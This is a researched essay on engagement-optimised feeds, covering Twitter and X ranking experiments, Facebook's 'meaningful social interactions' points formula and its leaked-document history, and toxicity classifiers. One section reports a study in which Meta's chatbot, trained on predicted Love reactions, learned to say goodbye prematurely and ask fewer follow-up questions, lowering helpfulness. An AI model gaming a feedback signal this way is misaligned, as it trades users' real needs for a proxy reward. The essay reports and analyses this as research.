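If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would place the algorithm's average tweet at about the 68th percentile of the chronological tweets for anger, and a difference of 0.06 would place it at the 52nd percentile for how much users wanted it.

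Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the algorithmic feed. Yet it selected political tweets that people wanted less than the ones they would have seen without it. This is good evidence that a feed can increase engagement while showing people content they value less, at least for politics and if people's answers are a fair guide to what they value. Across all tweets, people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, but this gain was small compared with the increase in anger.

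Milli and colleagues also tested an alternative feed. They scored each of the roughly 20 tweets that a person had rated as 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" or −1 for "no", and built the feed from the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. This feed had less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than the algorithm's feed, and more happiness.

The new feed reduced hostility mostly by dropping tweets from the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. People's views of the two sides did not differ significantly between the new feed and the algorithm's. A modified version of the new feed, which broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, greatly reduced hostility without showing people more of their own side.

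These re-rankings were exploratory and drew on very few tweets. Twitter's algorithm had already picked about half of those tweets for engagement, so there may have been few civil ones from the other side to choose from. Participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a large election survey. The chronological feed reflected more than people's own choices, because over the years the algorithm had influenced whom they followed and what those accounts posted.

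### Replies to posts people disagree with

More recent evidence points to replies in particular. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American X users in September and October 2024. They asked participants which values mattered to them, meaning principles such as caring, tradition and independence, and used a language model to label the values expressed in the posts in their feeds.

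People's principles had an average correlation of 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with those in posts the algorithm promoted. The posts people liked or reposted tended to match their principles, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlations were near zero, at −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans.

Epstein and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which someone argues with a post she objects to, the system treats her reply as interest and shows her more posts like it, and she argues with those too. The researchers have not tested this causally, and they have little evidence on replies. Their analysis covers 961 labelled actions by 149 people. Replies made up 6.8% of the engagement they describe, and if the same share applies to the labelled actions, only about 65 were replies.

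The result seems to conflict with the 2021 estimates by Milli, Belli and Hardt, in which a reply was almost as good a sign of value as a like. Both could be right, since a person may be glad to have seen a post she disagrees with. But the 2021 estimates do not rule out that many replies are objections.

### Experiments with chronological feeds

Switching off engagement ranking does not necessarily give people a better feed. In the largest experiments, run in 2020, Facebook and Instagram gave randomly chosen users a roughly chronological feed. Cunningham and colleagues report, from a 2023 study by Guess and colleagues, that time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. The share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram.

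Twitter had kept a group of users on a chronological feed since 2016. In a 2022 paper, Bandy and Lazovich found that this group saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users, but the rate of "marginally abusive" posts among those posts was about 8% higher.

A defender of engagement ranking can fairly point out that people used the ranked feeds more and saw less rubbish on them. Even if people on Facebook's unranked feed saw a fifth fewer posts, a 70% rise in the untrustworthy share would still mean they saw about a third more untrustworthy posts in total.

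But the ordinary feeds in these experiments did not rank by engagement alone. They also used quality scores, which rate a post regardless of who is viewing it, to demote spam, clickbait or abuse. Switching to a chronological feed removed both the engagement predictions and at least some of the quality scores.

Suppose, hypothetically, that 5% of the posts in a chronological feed are untrustworthy, that ranking by engagement raises this to 6%, and that adding quality scores then halves it to 3%. Someone who moved from the feed with both to the chronological one would see 67% more untrustworthy posts, even though engagement ranking had made the feed worse. The experiments by Guess and colleagues and by Bandy and Lazovich cannot distinguish this case from one in which engagement ranking itself improves the feed. Distinguishing them would require a group whose feed ranks by engagement without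 quality scores.

The same caution applies to the Twitter audit, which compared a chronological feed with Twitter's whole system. It also measured different things, since an angry tweet can come from a trustworthy source.

It is less clear whether any of this changes people for long. Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on polarisation, but *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be careful with that result. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Switching the algorithm on for people who had been using the chronological feed raised engagement by 0.14 SD and moved their policy priorities in a conservative direction by 0.11 SD. Switching it off for people who had been using the algorithmic feed did not reverse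 the shift in attitudes, partly, the researchers think, because people kept following accounts they had found through the algorithm. An experiment that only removes an algorithm can therefore miss effects the algorithm has already had.

Neither switch had a significant effect on polarisation or well-being, although engagement rose among people who switched the algorithm on. A change of feed may have too small an effect on how people feel about their lives to show up in such a broad measure.

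### Whether a longer horizon helps

Many of the problems with engagement seem to come from measuring it too soon. A misleading title wins a click, but the viewer leaves after a few seconds and may eventually stop visiting the site. A platform that waits longer before judging a post should make fewer such mistakes. YouTube followed this logic when it moved from clicks to watch time, and the benefits of demoting tabloid-style videos appeared only in the longer run.

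Facebook ran a longer test in the opposite direction. It gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality scores, and the scores against clickbait and "ad farms" turned out to matter most. Cunningham and colleagues report that after one month these users were more active by most measures and viewed around 0.4% more posts, so even a month-long test would have supported removing the quality scores. After two years, however, they were less active than everyone else.

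Measuring engagement over a longer period removes some of the provocation from E in the earlier arithmetic. Watch time excludes clicks that people regret within seconds, and retention excludes sessions that put them off coming back. But a longer period cannot exclude habit. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user who gains nothing from her visits still returns, so a platform that maximises her visits over ten years has no more reason to help her than one that maximises them over a week.

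Retention also doesn't measure harm to other people. The long-running experiments that Cunningham and colleagues describe measured only the users whose feeds had changed, not their friends or the people who wrote the posts. Such an experiment would record a gain if a more combative feed kept one user coming back, even if his insults drove strangers away.

The successes also concern posts that viewers come to resent, such as clickbait and tabloid videos. People may not tire of attacks on the other party in the same way. Encouragingly, though, Milli and colleagues cite an experiment by Piccardi and colleagues in which moving hostile posts down people's Twitter feeds did not reduce how much they liked and shared.

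Because retention is slow to measure, platforms also optimise a quick signal that correlates with it, which brings back the original difficulty.

### A chatbot trained on Love reactions

Meta optimised its chatbot, Meta AI, for an engagement signal. Users can press and hold an answer to leave a heart, called a Love reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, chose this signal because its meaning seemed clear, there was enough of it, and people who left hearts were more likely to be active in their second week. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received one.

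The researchers first trained a model on a million examples to predict whether an answer would receive a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of which Meta had trained to attract hearts, the model's predictions correlated closely (0.95) with the change in the number of hearts users gave.

They then trained new versions of the chatbot to score well on a weighted mix of helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, much as a feed adds up predicted actions. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

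| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

The chatbot became more cheerful and began to say goodbye. People often leave a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have a heart in the training data. The aggressive version said goodbye to people who had typed "ok" or gibberish, sometimes several turns in a row. Both new versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one.

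The chatbot produced more of the sentences that had gone along with hearts, rather than asking for hearts as some creators ask for likes. This is close to causal Goodhart, because a conversation that has gone well leads to both a farewell and a heart, but producing the farewell does not make the conversation go well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example, in which informative answers tend to be long and a system trained on people's ratings learns to write longer answers that are no better. Han and colleagues had guarded against that problem, and their chatbot's answers barely changed in length, but it learned to produce more farewells instead.

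The link between hearts and retention did not make hearts a safe target either. It came from observing which users left hearts, and those users may simply have already liked the chatbot. The live test measured hearts but not whether users came back, and ending conversations early seems unlikely to retain them. Han and colleagues propose counting predicted hearts only when an answer also scores highly for helpfulness, so that a goodbye would not be rewarded unless the user was ready to leave.

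## Facebook's measure of meaningful social interactions

Seven years before Meta published its work on Love reactions, the company, then called Facebook, rebuilt its main feed around a points system for reactions, comments and shares. It called this measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Outsiders know how the system worked because Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed many internal documents in 2021.

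### Why Facebook changed its feed

Facebook began the change to News Feed on 11 January 2018, according to Reuters' *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018). Adam Mosseri, who ran the feed, said showing more posts from friends and family would leave less room for publishers and businesses, Nieman Lab reported at the time.

Facebook's public reason was users' well-being. A month earlier, in *Hard Questions*, Facebook researchers Ginsberg and Burke (2017) had written that people who spend a lot of time reading without interacting tend to feel worse afterwards, while people who talk with close friends tend to feel better. Researchers still debate this contrast. In a study that Facebook ran with Carnegie Mellon University, people who sent or received more messages and comments reported less loneliness, and the effect was stronger among close friends. But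 Ginsberg and Burke also cited a study in which people who liked twice as many posts as average reported worse mental health.

Facebook also had a commercial reason. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report on the leaked documents, describes how comments, likes and reshares fell during 2017. People had been writing fewer personal posts for years, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. A data scientist later said that teams "never really figured out why metrics declined", although they suspected the growth of video and other professional content. In a training video, one employee connected the two reasons by saying, "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

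Both reasons favoured conversation over video, so Facebook could act on both with a single measure. But MSI measured only whether people interacted more, so Facebook had to ask people whether they felt better.

### How Facebook set the points

Facebook staff built the first version of the measure in little more than a month. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (Metz, 2021) describes how they did it, based on an internal note from December 2017. Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five of its largest countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Who they interacted with mattered more to them than the type of interaction. Many put a low value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

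Facebook also ran experiments in which some posts received slightly more likes and others slightly more comments. Staff used the results to predict how many further posts people would write after each kind of feedback. The points therefore partly reflect how well an action keeps people posting, which is not the same as how meaningful they find it.

The note gives these points for the first half of 2018:

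| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction such as Love or Angry, or a reshare without text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Whether a comment counted as "significant" depended mainly on its length. It needed at least five different "tokens", which are roughly words. A hostile comment such as "You should be ashamed of yourself" would have earned 30 points, while "Congratulations, darling" would have been too short. Very short comments still counted, though. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, report that until 2020 a comment containing only a full stop was worth 15 likes.

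Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were. Metz gives two of these numbers, 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A stranger's long comment therefore earned 9 points, while a friend's like earned 1 if the multiplier for friends was 1.

The survey had found that the person interacting mattered more than the type of interaction, but the formula seems to have given more weight to the type. A long comment counted 30 times as much as a like, while a friend's action counted only about three times as much as the same action by a stranger. To give relationships the same 30-fold range, Facebook would have had to set the multiplier for friends at 9.

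Jenna Burrell, director of research at the non-profit Data & Society, told Metz that Facebook's survey work looked quite limited, because the note does not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. A Facebook spokeswoman replied that the measure was based on a "significant amount" of research, and that the company had tested it on some users at three strengths before the launch.

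Facebook used MSI at several of the levels that Cunningham and colleagues distinguish. The ranking formula favoured posts predicted to produce meaningful social interactions, and the News Feed team adopted the measure as a goal. Executives also used it to decide which changes to launch, as later disputes over fixes showed.

### Two posts under the formula

Suppose one user announces the birth of a child and another posts something provocative about immigrants. This example uses invented numbers and leaves out the multipliers for now.

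| | Birth announcement | Provocation |
|---|---|---|
| Likes (1 point each) | 60 → 60 | 10 → 10 |
| Love reactions (5 points each) | 10 → 50 | 0 → 0 |
| Angry reactions (5 points each) | 0 → 0 | 20 → 100 |
| Long comments (30 points each) | 4 → 120 | 12 → 360 |
| **Total** | **230** | **470** |

The birth announcement gets 74 responses and the provocation 42, but the provocation scores about twice as much. Not counting Angry reactions would lower the provocation's score to 370, still well above the birth announcement's, because most of the provocation's points come from comments. The birth announcement would then score higher only if a long comment were worth less than 12.5 points.

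Whether the multipliers put the birth announcement ahead of the provocation depends on who is arguing. If friends wrote all the responses to the birth announcement, it would score 230. The provocation's original total of 470 would fall to 141 if strangers wrote all its responses, and to 235 if members of the same group wrote them, which is still five points more than the birth announcement. If friends or relatives wrote them, the total would stay at 470.

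### Effects on users

MSI achieved much of what Facebook wanted commercially. Hagey and Horwitz report that in tests in August 2018 the change slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. Time on the platform declined, as Zuckerberg had said it would. However, according to a November 2019 note cited by Metz, MSI increased revenue and the time people spent looking at their News Feeds. The two accounts may refer to different periods or different measures of time, and neither gives figures that would resolve the discrepancy.

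The benefits also varied by country and faded. By April 2018, according to the same 2019 note, relying on MSI was reducing the number of daily Facebook users on Android phones in India. By the end of September, Facebook was giving more space to video in 11 countries. Early in 2019, the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI was no longer an effective way to increase visits.

Evidence that users benefited is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues report that in a 2018 comparison with a holdout group, MSI raised the number of people giving the highest satisfaction rating by 0.5%. Even in very large samples, MSI had barely significant or non-significant effects on satisfaction with News Feed, its relevance, and whether it showed the people who mattered to users. Facebook also surveyed 100,000 people to compare the new ranking with a six-month holdout and found no difference in general well-being.

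A small sample is unlikely to explain that last result. If half of those surveyed were in each group, the survey could reliably have detected a difference as small as about 0.02 standard deviations. Any average gain in well-being over six months was therefore probably very small, even though well-being was the public reason for the change. Some groups may still have gained while others lost.

Favoring posts from close connections seems to have worked as Facebook intended. According to a memo that Hagey and Horwitz quote, these posts were more trustworthy than posts from distant acquaintances, and users found them more meaningful. Hagey and Horwitz attribute the harm to another part of the change, which rewarded comments and reshares.

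In the summer of 2018, Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly and found that many thought their feeds had gotten worse. Without a control group, such a finding cannot show whether MSI or some other change that year was responsible. It does not necessarily contradict the small gain in satisfaction, since people on the old ranking might have become even less happy.

A holdout comparison can also miss a harm that reaches both groups. If a newspaper starts writing angrier posts because they do well under the new ranking, people on the old ranking see those posts too. The difference between the groups would then understate MSI's effect on Facebook as a whole.

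### How publishers and parties adapted

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that its ranking system was rewarding divisive posts. His example was a BuzzFeed post, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many of the comments came from people who attacked BuzzFeed for publishing it or argued with each other about race. BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals, meanwhile, had trouble reaching readers. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform."

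Peretti had a commercial interest in the matter, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But Facebook's own researchers then looked into it, and in a memo that November one of them reported that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments got more clicks, and that the pattern extended well beyond BuzzFeed to other popular publishers. This is a correlation, and disputes may break out more often under articles that many people would have read anyway. The researcher still warned that some publishers would exploit the pattern.

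Political parties gave Facebook similar accounts. Two Facebook researchers wrote in April 2019 that one Polish party's social media team had shifted its posts from about half negative to 80% negative and had explicitly attributed the change to the new algorithm. Spanish parties told the company that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. According to Metz, parties also said that engagement with their positive posts and policy posts had fallen dramatically, so a party that stayed polite would have lost part of its audience.

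The Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own behaviour, and parties have a reason to blame Facebook for their tone. Hagey and Horwitz also mention that the company Constella Intelligence measured a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages over the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017. That rise is weak evidence about MSI, because the period began before the change and a constitutional crisis would have raised tempers anyway. The parties' testimony carries more weight because Facebook's researchers heard the same complaint in Taiwan and India, and because the points did reward what the parties said they rewarded.

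Political parties could get real comments by attacking their opponents, so they did not need to cheat by buying fake ones. This is still what Manheim and Garrabrant call adversarial Goodhart.

### The Angry reaction

Facebook had given extra weight to reactions before MSI. In 2017 it counted each of the five newer ones (Love, Haha, Wow, Sad and Angry) as five likes, reasoning that choosing one took more effort than pressing "like" and showed a stronger response. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the Washington Post's coverage, by Merrill and Oremus, left the impression that Facebook had singled out anger for promotion. Facebook had given all five reactions the same weight, and it took three years to change this.

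| Date | Value of an Angry reaction, in likes | Value of a Love reaction, in likes |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, first cut | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

Merrill and Oremus report that a staff member warned early on that favouring "controversial" posts might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. Zuckerberg once publicly encouraged people to use the Angry reaction to show dislike, although at the time the reaction made Facebook show similar posts more often. In 2019 data scientists confirmed that Angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic political posts and low-quality news.

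Staff had reasons to hesitate about giving reactions different values. One called anger a "core human emotion", and another pointed out that posts that make people angry may be essential to protests against corrupt governments. Reactions also mean different things in different countries. Metz quotes a December 2019 note explaining that people in Myanmar take a Haha reaction to a serious post as an insult. A 2019 proposal to value reactions differently nearly launched worldwide before Facebook dropped it.

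Merrill and Oremus report that research finally persuaded the company by showing that people consistently disliked receiving Angry reactions on their own posts, whether from friends or strangers. Public relations also played a part. According to a July 2020 document, staff asked the communications department whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend.

After Facebook cut the weight of the Angry reaction to zero, users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, and their level of activity did not change. Merrill and Oremus don't give the size of these effects, but the usage figures make the unchanged activity plausible. People clicked Angry 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes and 11 billion Love reactions. Even at five points each, Angry reactions would have contributed about 2.1 billion points a week, against 55 billion from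 Love. They made up a small part of the total score but a large part of the score of certain posts, so Facebook could stop counting them and change which posts did well without changing much else.

Under the September 2020 weights, the birth announcement in the invented example would score 200 points and the provocation 370, if long comments were still worth 30. Around this time, Facebook also stopped counting single-character comments and deleted comments, but this would not affect the twelve long, furious comments on the provocation.

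Facebook also tried to push bad posts down after the system had scored them. When it judged a post to be harmful, it could cut the score in half. The average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached as much as a billion. A post with a score that high would stay at the top of the feed even after its score was halved.

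### Downstream MSI

The formula also included a term called "downstream MSI", which raised a post in someone's feed if Facebook predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it.

Suppose a user has a 1% chance of writing a long comment on a post. At 30 points per long comment, that adds 0.3 points to the post's score. Suppose she also has a 1% chance of sharing the post, and her share would lead to 20 long comments from other people. If the system counts those comments the same way, they add 0.01 × 20 × 30 = 6 points. The post then rises in her feed mainly because of comments expected from people she may never have met. Facebook has not published the actual calculation, so this example shows only the principle.

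The downstream term favours posts that spread far beyond the people who wrote them, even though the measure was meant to bring friends and family together. Hagey and Horwitz quote Facebook researchers who found misinformation, toxicity and violent content "inordinately prevalent among reshares". In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", where the viewer is neither a friend nor a follower of the person who first posted. Others later focused on the downstream term. Early tests showed that reducing it for civic and health posts curbed false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020.

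Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed to Zuckerberg that Facebook extend the change to other kinds of content. According to her April 2020 memo, he was open to testing it but not to launching it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Any correction to the measure therefore had to avoid lowering it. Because hostile comments also earned points, a change that removed many of them would have looked like a loss.

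Limiting the repair to civic and health posts created a further difficulty, because software first has to recognise which posts are civic. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal document, explains that its software missed many civic posts in countries at risk of violence. Staff therefore planned a month-long test in most of the highest-risk countries outside the United States, with three separate changes and a control group:

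- slow down posts that were moving quickly along a chain of reshares
- reduce the reach of posts that people had already reshared at least twice
- remove the downstream term for all content, whatever its subject

None of these changes requires anyone to judge what a post says. The designers thought this would make the changes easier to defend and help catch harmful posts that fact-checkers and software had missed. They planned to judge the results by the amount of misinformation and inflammatory content, but also by MSI and the number of visits.

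In 2021 Facebook went further with political posts. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal statement that the company had stopped counting predicted comments and shares when ranking civic content. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, told Hagey and Horwitz that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the disadvantages of engagement measures outweighed the benefits. In the invented example, this change would remove the provocation's 360 points for comments if the software recognised the post as political.

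An experiment on Facebook supports the decision to reduce the influence of reshares. During the 2020 US election, the company and academic researchers removed reshared posts from some users' feeds. Those users saw substantially less political content from untrustworthy sources, but their underlying attitudes did not shift. Tech Policy Press considers the drop in exposure consistent with what reportedly happened when Facebook stopped optimising for comments and shares.

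### Facebook's defence

Facebook's public response was mostly about polarisation. "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," its spokesman Andy Stone said in 2021, adding that some partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades. In a memo to staff, Facebook pointed out that polarisation had fallen in several countries where many people use social media. Both points are evidence against Facebook being the main cause of polarisation, but they don't address its own data scientists' narrower complaint that MSI had "unhealthy side effects" on political posts and news.

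The company also stood by its original reason. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, a spokesperson said research showed that meaningful engagement with friends and family was better for well-being than the alternative. This may well be true of conversations between friends, but the formula also gave points for comments between strangers, and the company's own survey had found no effect on well-being.

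More modestly, Backstrom said that people will exploit any optimisation in some way, and that Facebook had a team to find and limit the damage. Hagey and Horwitz describe that team's work, but they also show that Facebook weighed its proposals against the engagement it expected to lose.

### What the leaked documents can support

Most of the evidence about MSI comes from notes that employees wrote for each other. Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* acknowledged that reporters, its writer included, had been naive about the role of posts on Workplace, the company's internal network. A post there might announce a launch or give one person's opinion. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, 2022) indexes launch announcements, but also an open discussion about whether comments made of stickers deserved fewer points and a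 lament for a discontinued staff tool.

Cameron and colleagues did not publish the first and third parts of a five-part series of notes explaining MSI because those parts contained sensitive information. Accounts also differ on basic figures. Metz reports that an RSVP was worth 15 points, while Hagey and Horwitz report 30. They may have seen different versions of the formula, which Facebook kept revising.

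The documents show what Facebook's weights were, what its staff believed and which proposals it turned down more clearly than they show how much MSI affected public life. Outside data cannot easily fill that gap. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) tracks reactions to news over nearly a decade, but describes only the combined result of many changes, including the 2018 change and later cuts to civic content.

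### What Meta ranks by in 2026

Meta lists the predictions it uses but does not publish the weights in its formula. Its longest account of Feed ranking, as it stood in March 2026, covers posts from friends, groups and pages that a user already follows. The account mentions more than 100 prediction models, sorted by how well they indicate value.

Much of the old measure remains in this list. The top group includes how likely someone is to "meaningfully interact" with a post, which Meta defines as some combination of commenting, liking, reacting, sharing "and/or spending time viewing it". Viewing time is included even though the 2018 change was supposed to give less importance to time spent. The same group includes the number of further comments a post will get if the user comments on it or shares it, which closely resembles downstream MSI. Predictions about Angry reactions now reduce a post's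 reach. Meta also uses surveys to predict whether people would call a post "worth your time".

Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated on 24 June 2026, gives a shorter selection of predictions for the same kind of posts. It starts with how likely someone is to scroll past a post and also includes skipping videos, clicking "Show more" and having a strong intent to interact with a connection. For posts from accounts that users don't follow, Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, updated the same day, lists viewing time first, followed by predictions such as sharing a post, clicking the "X" to dismiss it, liking it and taking a screenshot. Neither description uses the word "meaningful" or lists a prediction about whether a conversation is friendly.

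## Friendly and hostile exchanges with the same numbers

A platform can't tell whether a conversation is friendly from the number of comments alone. Five invented threads illustrate this, each with 14 comments from four people. Two of the people reply to each other in a single chain of ten comments, and the other two each write two comments directly under the post.

- Thread A: Maya wants to organise a school reunion. She and an old friend settle the date, insulting each other cheerfully as they go ("You absolute idiot, I've missed you").
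- Thread B: Under a local newspaper's post about parking charges, two strangers trade insults, and two more join in.
- Thread C: Omar posts that his city should ban cars from the centre. A stranger attacks the idea and both lose their tempers, but in the last comment of the chain Omar admits that he hadn't thought about disabled residents and has changed his mind.
- Thread D: Helen posts about the family that has just moved into her street. She and her neighbours agree, warmly and without a rude word, that "people like that" never learn to look after a house. The family never sees the thread.
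- Thread E: Ruth posts that her father has died. Two of his cousins talk about his illness and how much they miss him, and two other relatives say how sorry they are. Ruth doesn't feel able to reply.

Each of the five threads has 14 comments, four participants, five direct replies to the post and a chain ten comments deep. A formula that uses only these numbers must give all the threads the same score. For example, if every comment is long enough to count as "significant", Facebook's 2018 points system gives each thread 420 points before adjusting for closeness.

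Most people would probably want a feed to rank the reunion, the dispute and the condolences above the insults and the gossip about the new family. That is the assumed goal in the examples below.

### What size and shape reveal

Real threads differ in length, and length carries some information. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Conversations Gone Alright*, looked for measures of prosocial behaviour, meaning behaviour intended to help or benefit others. Two annotators read 2,388 pairs of Reddit conversations and chose the more prosocial one in each pair. The researchers then checked how well 22 measures matched those choices, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

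| Measure | Agreement with the annotators |
|---|---|
| Links to educational sites | 0.62 |
| Turns in the longest two-person conversation | 0.62 |
| Total number of comments | 0.60 |
| Depth of the longest chain | 0.54 |
| Number of compliments | 0.54 |
| Share of replies that are not toxic | 0.34 |
| Number of thank-yous | 0.32 |
| Average supportiveness | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Average politeness | 0.03 (not significant) |

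This is good evidence for counting comments, because long conversations between two people matched the annotators' idea of prosocial behaviour better than an absence of toxic replies did. But the annotators chose which conversation contained *more* prosocial behaviour, and a long conversation has more room for it. Average politeness and supportiveness, which don't grow with length, were almost unrelated to the annotators' choices. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because the number of toxic replies also grows with length and counted against a conversation (−0.29).

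The shape of a thread can also help predict controversy. Hessel and Lee (2019), in *Something's Brewing! Early Prediction of Controversy-causing Posts from Discussion Features*, call a post controversial when it splits a community's votes. They studied about 15,000 posts with at least 30 comments each, from six Reddit communities. Upvotes averaged 66% to 72% of all votes on the controversial posts, depending on the community, and 90% to 93% on the others.

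Their models used a post's text and time of posting to tell the two groups apart with 65% to 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy improved in five of the six communities when the models also used comments from the first three hours. In one community, comments from the first 15 minutes were enough to improve accuracy, although the average thread had only four comments by then.

Most of the improvement came from the words in the comments, but the words didn't transfer well between communities. "My parents" was a sign of controversy in a forum about personal finance and a sign of agreement in one about relationships. Hessel and Lee tested a model that used the text of early comments, their speed (such as how quickly replies arrive) and their shape (such as what share of comments answer the post directly). On the AskMen community, it was 65.6% accurate when trained on AskMen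 but only 55.8% accurate when trained on AskWomen. Without the text, switching the training community hardly reduced accuracy.

Even a perfect prediction of controversy would not sort the five threads, because the insults and the dispute would probably both split the votes, while Helen's neighbours would all approve of her post. Hessel and Lee say controversy isn't necessarily bad, since a spirited debate can be good for a community.

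### Adding features one at a time

A platform might start with reaction types, rewarding Love and penalising Angry, which would rank the reunion above the insults. But Helen's neighbours also press Love, and people reading about a death press Sad. Haha doesn't help much, because people use it both to laugh with old friends and to mock strangers they are quarrelling with.

A simple sentiment score, which subtracts the number of negative words in a text from the number of positive ones, makes the problem worse. The condolences score as low as the insults because they contain words like "sorry", "pain" and "miss". The dispute also scores low, while the gossip about the new family scores high because it is full of "lovely" and "so true".

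A toxicity score estimates how rude people would find a comment. It would be high for the insults and low for the condolences, but the word "idiot" would also raise it for the reunion, and it might be low for Helen's thread.

Ranking exchanges by how close the participants' relationship is separates the reunion and the condolences from the insults. Facebook's 2017 survey gives the idea some support, since people cared more about who interacted with them than about how. But this approach wrongly ranks the gossip between neighbours who share a prejudice above the dispute in which strangers persuade each other.

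A reply from the post's author suggests that the author welcomed the conversation. Maya, Omar and Helen all reply. The newspaper doesn't reply, which correctly counts against the insults, but Ruth doesn't either.

The platform could also wait to see what happens next. If one of the quarrelling strangers blocks the other, that strongly suggests the exchange went badly. If two people talk again within a month, it may have gone well, although people also return to continue a quarrel. This evidence arrives too late to rank the thread, so the platform would have to train a model on old threads to predict blocks or renewed contact in new ones. Omar and the stranger never meet again, so judging by renewed contact would group their dispute with the insults. Blocks also provide no evidence from the family in Helen's street, who can't block anyone over a thread they have never seen.

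The table puts these features together. The toxicity scores are invented and belong to the rudest comment in each thread.

| Feature | A: reunion | B: insults | C: dispute | D: gossip | E: condolences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main reactions | Love, Haha | Angry, Haha | Angry, Like | Love, Haha | Sad |
| Sentiment | positive | negative | negative | positive | negative |
| Highest toxicity score | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
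| Participants know each other | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Author replies | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Someone blocks another participant | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Main pair talk again | yes | no | no | yes | yes |

Helen's thread does at least as well as every other thread on every row. It matches the reunion on everything except toxicity, where it scores better. So no set of weights can rank the reunion, the dispute or the condolences above it, as long as each feature counts in the direction a designer would expect and Love gets at least as much weight as Sad. Adding more features of this kind would not necessarily help, because they all describe the people in the conversation, and the person harmed is not one of them.

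Five threads chosen to be difficult can't show how often a real platform would make this mistake. A feed might contain a thousand friendly reunions for every thread like Helen's, and the features would then work well on average. But a system would have to use the meaning of the comments to tell the two apart, which is why some platforms and researchers have turned to language models.

### How toxicity classifiers go wrong

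A toxicity score comes from a classifier, a model trained on comments that people have rated. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, describe this process for Detoxify, an open-source classifier. Several raters say whether a comment is toxic, meaning so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it might make someone leave the discussion. The classifier learns to predict the share of raters who would say yes, so a comment that three in ten would call toxic should score 0.3.

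In a public competition, Detoxify scored a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 98.6% of the time. The competition treated the raters' answers as correct, so this result can't reveal the raters' mistakes, which cause several of the best-known problems.

Friends often swear at each other affectionately, and Detoxify's developers warn that swearing can raise its toxicity scores too much even when it is harmless. Context would usually show whether an insult is friendly, but *Conversations Gone Awry* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2018) points out that earlier projects had asked people to label comments in isolation. A rater who sees only "You absolute idiot", without a clue such as "I've missed you", cannot tell whether it is friendly.

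Reclaimed words cause similar trouble. Some gay people, for example, use old slurs for themselves and their friends with pride or humour. The same word from a hostile stranger is abuse, but a classifier given only the text of one comment has no information about who wrote it.

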